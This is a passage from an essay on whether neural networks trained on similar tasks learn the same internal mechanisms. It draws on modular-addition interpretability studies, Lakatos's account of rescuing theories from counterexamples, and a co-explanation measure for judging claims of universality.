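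Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the hypothesis in 2023. Their main criticism is that Wentworth's theorems don't prove the claim about convergence. The theorems concern which information is available far from a system, and they don't show that a learning system will pick up that information and organise its concepts around it. That requires a further argument. The reviewers also object that the definitions depend on how one first divides the world into variables. This is a serious problem for a theory of universality because, if different divisions give different abstractions, the theory has to explain why separate networks would all divide the world in the same way.

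### Different settings, same rhythm

A well-known result from neuroscience counts against the idea that a task determines its solution. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that produces rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Each version had three model cells, but the strengths of the connections and the cells' electrical properties varied. Versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different underlying arrangements can do the same job.

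If the same holds for artificial networks, good performance on a task reveals little about how a network does it. But the crustacean study is weaker evidence against universality than it may seem. The versions had different connection strengths but all started from the same three-cell layout, so whether they count as alike depends on which of the two a researcher compares.

The simulations also covered a wide range of possible settings, whether or not an animal would ever develop them. A task can have many solutions even though training nearly always finds the same few. One example, from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, is a network that adds numbers correctly using a single frequency. The right answer then beats the wrong ones by only a small margin, and networks rarely learn this solution. The theory can therefore allow for many possible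 solutions as long as it also predicts which ones training favours. It then has to include the training procedure, because the data and task are no longer enough.

Even the same data, task and training procedure may not be enough to make networks learn the same features. Networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the same reorderings of five objects, learned different matrix representations depending on their random seed. At most, the data, task and training procedure narrow the range of representations a network might learn, and a useful theory would predict by how much.

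### Rescuing a theory from a counterexample

A researcher who treats universality as a finding should become less confident in it when two networks differ. If they instead look for a new description under which the networks agree, they are treating universality as a theory that the evidence has to fit.

That can be legitimate science. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists often have good reason to protect a central idea from apparent counterexamples. But the revised theory should predict something new, and some of its predictions should succeed. A revision that only accommodates facts already known is a sign of decline. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this distinction to machine learning, where researchers judge a model by its performance on held-out examples as well as its fit to the training data.

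One of Lakatos's cases is an example of a good rescue. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception. Scientists eventually found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. This explanation removed the exception by changing the level of description, but it also implied that physicists could separate the two kinds and weigh them, which they did.

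The dispute over modular addition followed a similar course. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* says the universality hypothesis "appeared untenable" after the Clock and Pizza results and the rival accounts of networks that combine reorderings. It then proposed the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a single abstract algorithm for all the networks that do modular addition. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a standard method for searching a set of connected points. Programmers can store the data for this search in either of two ways, and the resulting programs differ in detail but follow the same steps.

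The paper reports that its researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus can be factorised. For addition modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, networks would then learn frequencies that give the remainders after division by 2, 3 and 11. But networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, alongside others that don't. The researchers found no meaningful difference between neurons using the two types of frequency, so they widened the idea of a coset to cover both.

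### Did the revisions predict anything new?

A critic can argue that the wider definition covers too much. The exact theorem made a risky prediction about which frequencies would appear, whereas approximate cosets allow any frequency. According to the paper's appendix, all sinusoidal functions satisfy its theorem about where neurons fire, and the proof is simple because of a "very powerful definition". In very wide networks, the researchers found a few neurons whose frequency was half a whole number, which contradicts earlier theories but still fits the definition of approximate cosets. That flexibility may be a strength, but it makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

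The paper counts the networks' preference for exact cosets modulo 66 as strong evidence for its algorithm. But before the researchers revised their hypothesis, they had seen a preference for frequencies that divide the modulus. In Lakatos's terms, the revision accommodates a known fact, so this evidence can't show that the revision was progress.

The best reply is that the paper correctly predicted roughly logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies that networks learn. Earlier studies had mostly examined prime moduli and a few seeds, so the prediction was new and could have failed. But the derivation adds up waves of the same form as the Clock scores and does not use approximate cosets. Someone who believed all these networks used the Clock method could have made the same prediction. Its success therefore supports the view that networks add numbers using waves, which all sides accept,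 more than it supports the unified algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have a stronger claim to a new prediction. Under certain conditions, their theorem rules out the circle that the Clock method requires, and they found a disc instead in the published Clock network. They also report that nobody had previously identified the torus, the other shape the theorem allows, in such networks. The disc showed that researchers had misdescribed part of the original counterexample, much as chemists had misdescribed chlorine by treating it as one kind of atom, and this is progress by Lakatos's standard.

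They also treat the disc as a flattened torus, so that the one design that usually forms a torus fits too, but this step predicts much less. The coordinates of the torus are the positions of the two input numbers on their circles. In the two designs without attention, each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of these positions before ReLU, so once the numbers lie on circles, the result has to be a torus or a projection of one, whatever the weights are. For the transformers, this shape is a genuine finding, because attention could have multiplied the positions instead of adding them.

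An anomaly at the output shows how people can also protect a theory in small ways. The researchers argue the output should form a ring, but their software sometimes classified it as a disc. They attribute this to the software's trouble detecting small holes, and say this was the cause in every case they checked by hand. The explanation is reasonable, and others could test it by repeating the measurement with a larger modulus, which would give more points around the hole.

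*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* makes the boldest prediction, conjecturing that networks trained on any mathematical group will use cosets or approximate cosets. This is still largely untested, but the paper openly presents it as a testable hypothesis. The term "hidden theory" better fits the conclusion of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. They introduce universality as the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and they conclude that their results recover it. But much of their evidence concerns the shape of activations, so it supports a different claim. The researchers changed what the hypothesis says, but anyone who read only the introduction and conclusion would think the original had survived.

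### Some description always matches

Researchers can make almost any difference between networks disappear by changing the level at which they describe them. Two networks that compute the same function match perfectly if researchers compare only inputs and outputs, but their weights will almost certainly differ if they were trained from different seeds. A claim of universality is therefore informative only if researchers choose the level of description beforehand and networks could differ at that level.

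Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a quantity called co-explanation that can make this more precise. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each one separately:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)) ]

Each probability is conditional on the explanation being true. The measure applies to observations in general, but if each x describes one network, it measures how much we can learn about some of the networks from the others.

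Suppose that every network trained to add modulo 113 uses five of the 56 possible frequencies. There are 3,819,816 possible sets, so it takes about 22 bits of information to specify one. Three claims about two such networks then have very different content:

| Claim | Do the networks agree? | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same set of frequencies, which could be any of the possible sets | Yes | 22 bits |
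| Each uses its own random set of five | Only in the number of frequencies | 0 bits |
| Both give the correct answer to every sum | Yes | 0 bits |

In the last row, the networks agree perfectly, but the task already determines the correct answers, so examining the first network reveals nothing more about the second. The first claim is much more informative, and a single pair of networks with different sets would refute it.

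Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as faithful only if it gives the same outputs as the network and its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer. This standard rules out the emptiest descriptions. If two networks share an algorithm, it has to be specific enough to describe what happens inside both of them. But the standard still allows many levels of description.

Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the correct one. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell, and can explain a nerve cell's firing by the opening and closing of channels in its membrane. They recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on the researcher's purpose. On this view, the question of whether networks are universal has no single answer unless it specifies a level.

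This pluralism would make the problem worse if researchers could choose the level after seeing the results. They can avoid that by choosing the purpose first. Someone who wants to copy an edit from one network to another needs directions or weights that correspond. Someone who wants to predict which sums a network is most likely to get wrong needs to know how its scores depend on the two numbers being added. The Pizza method gives low scores when the numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, and the Clock method does not, so two transformers with the same disc in their first layer can still count as different for that purpose.
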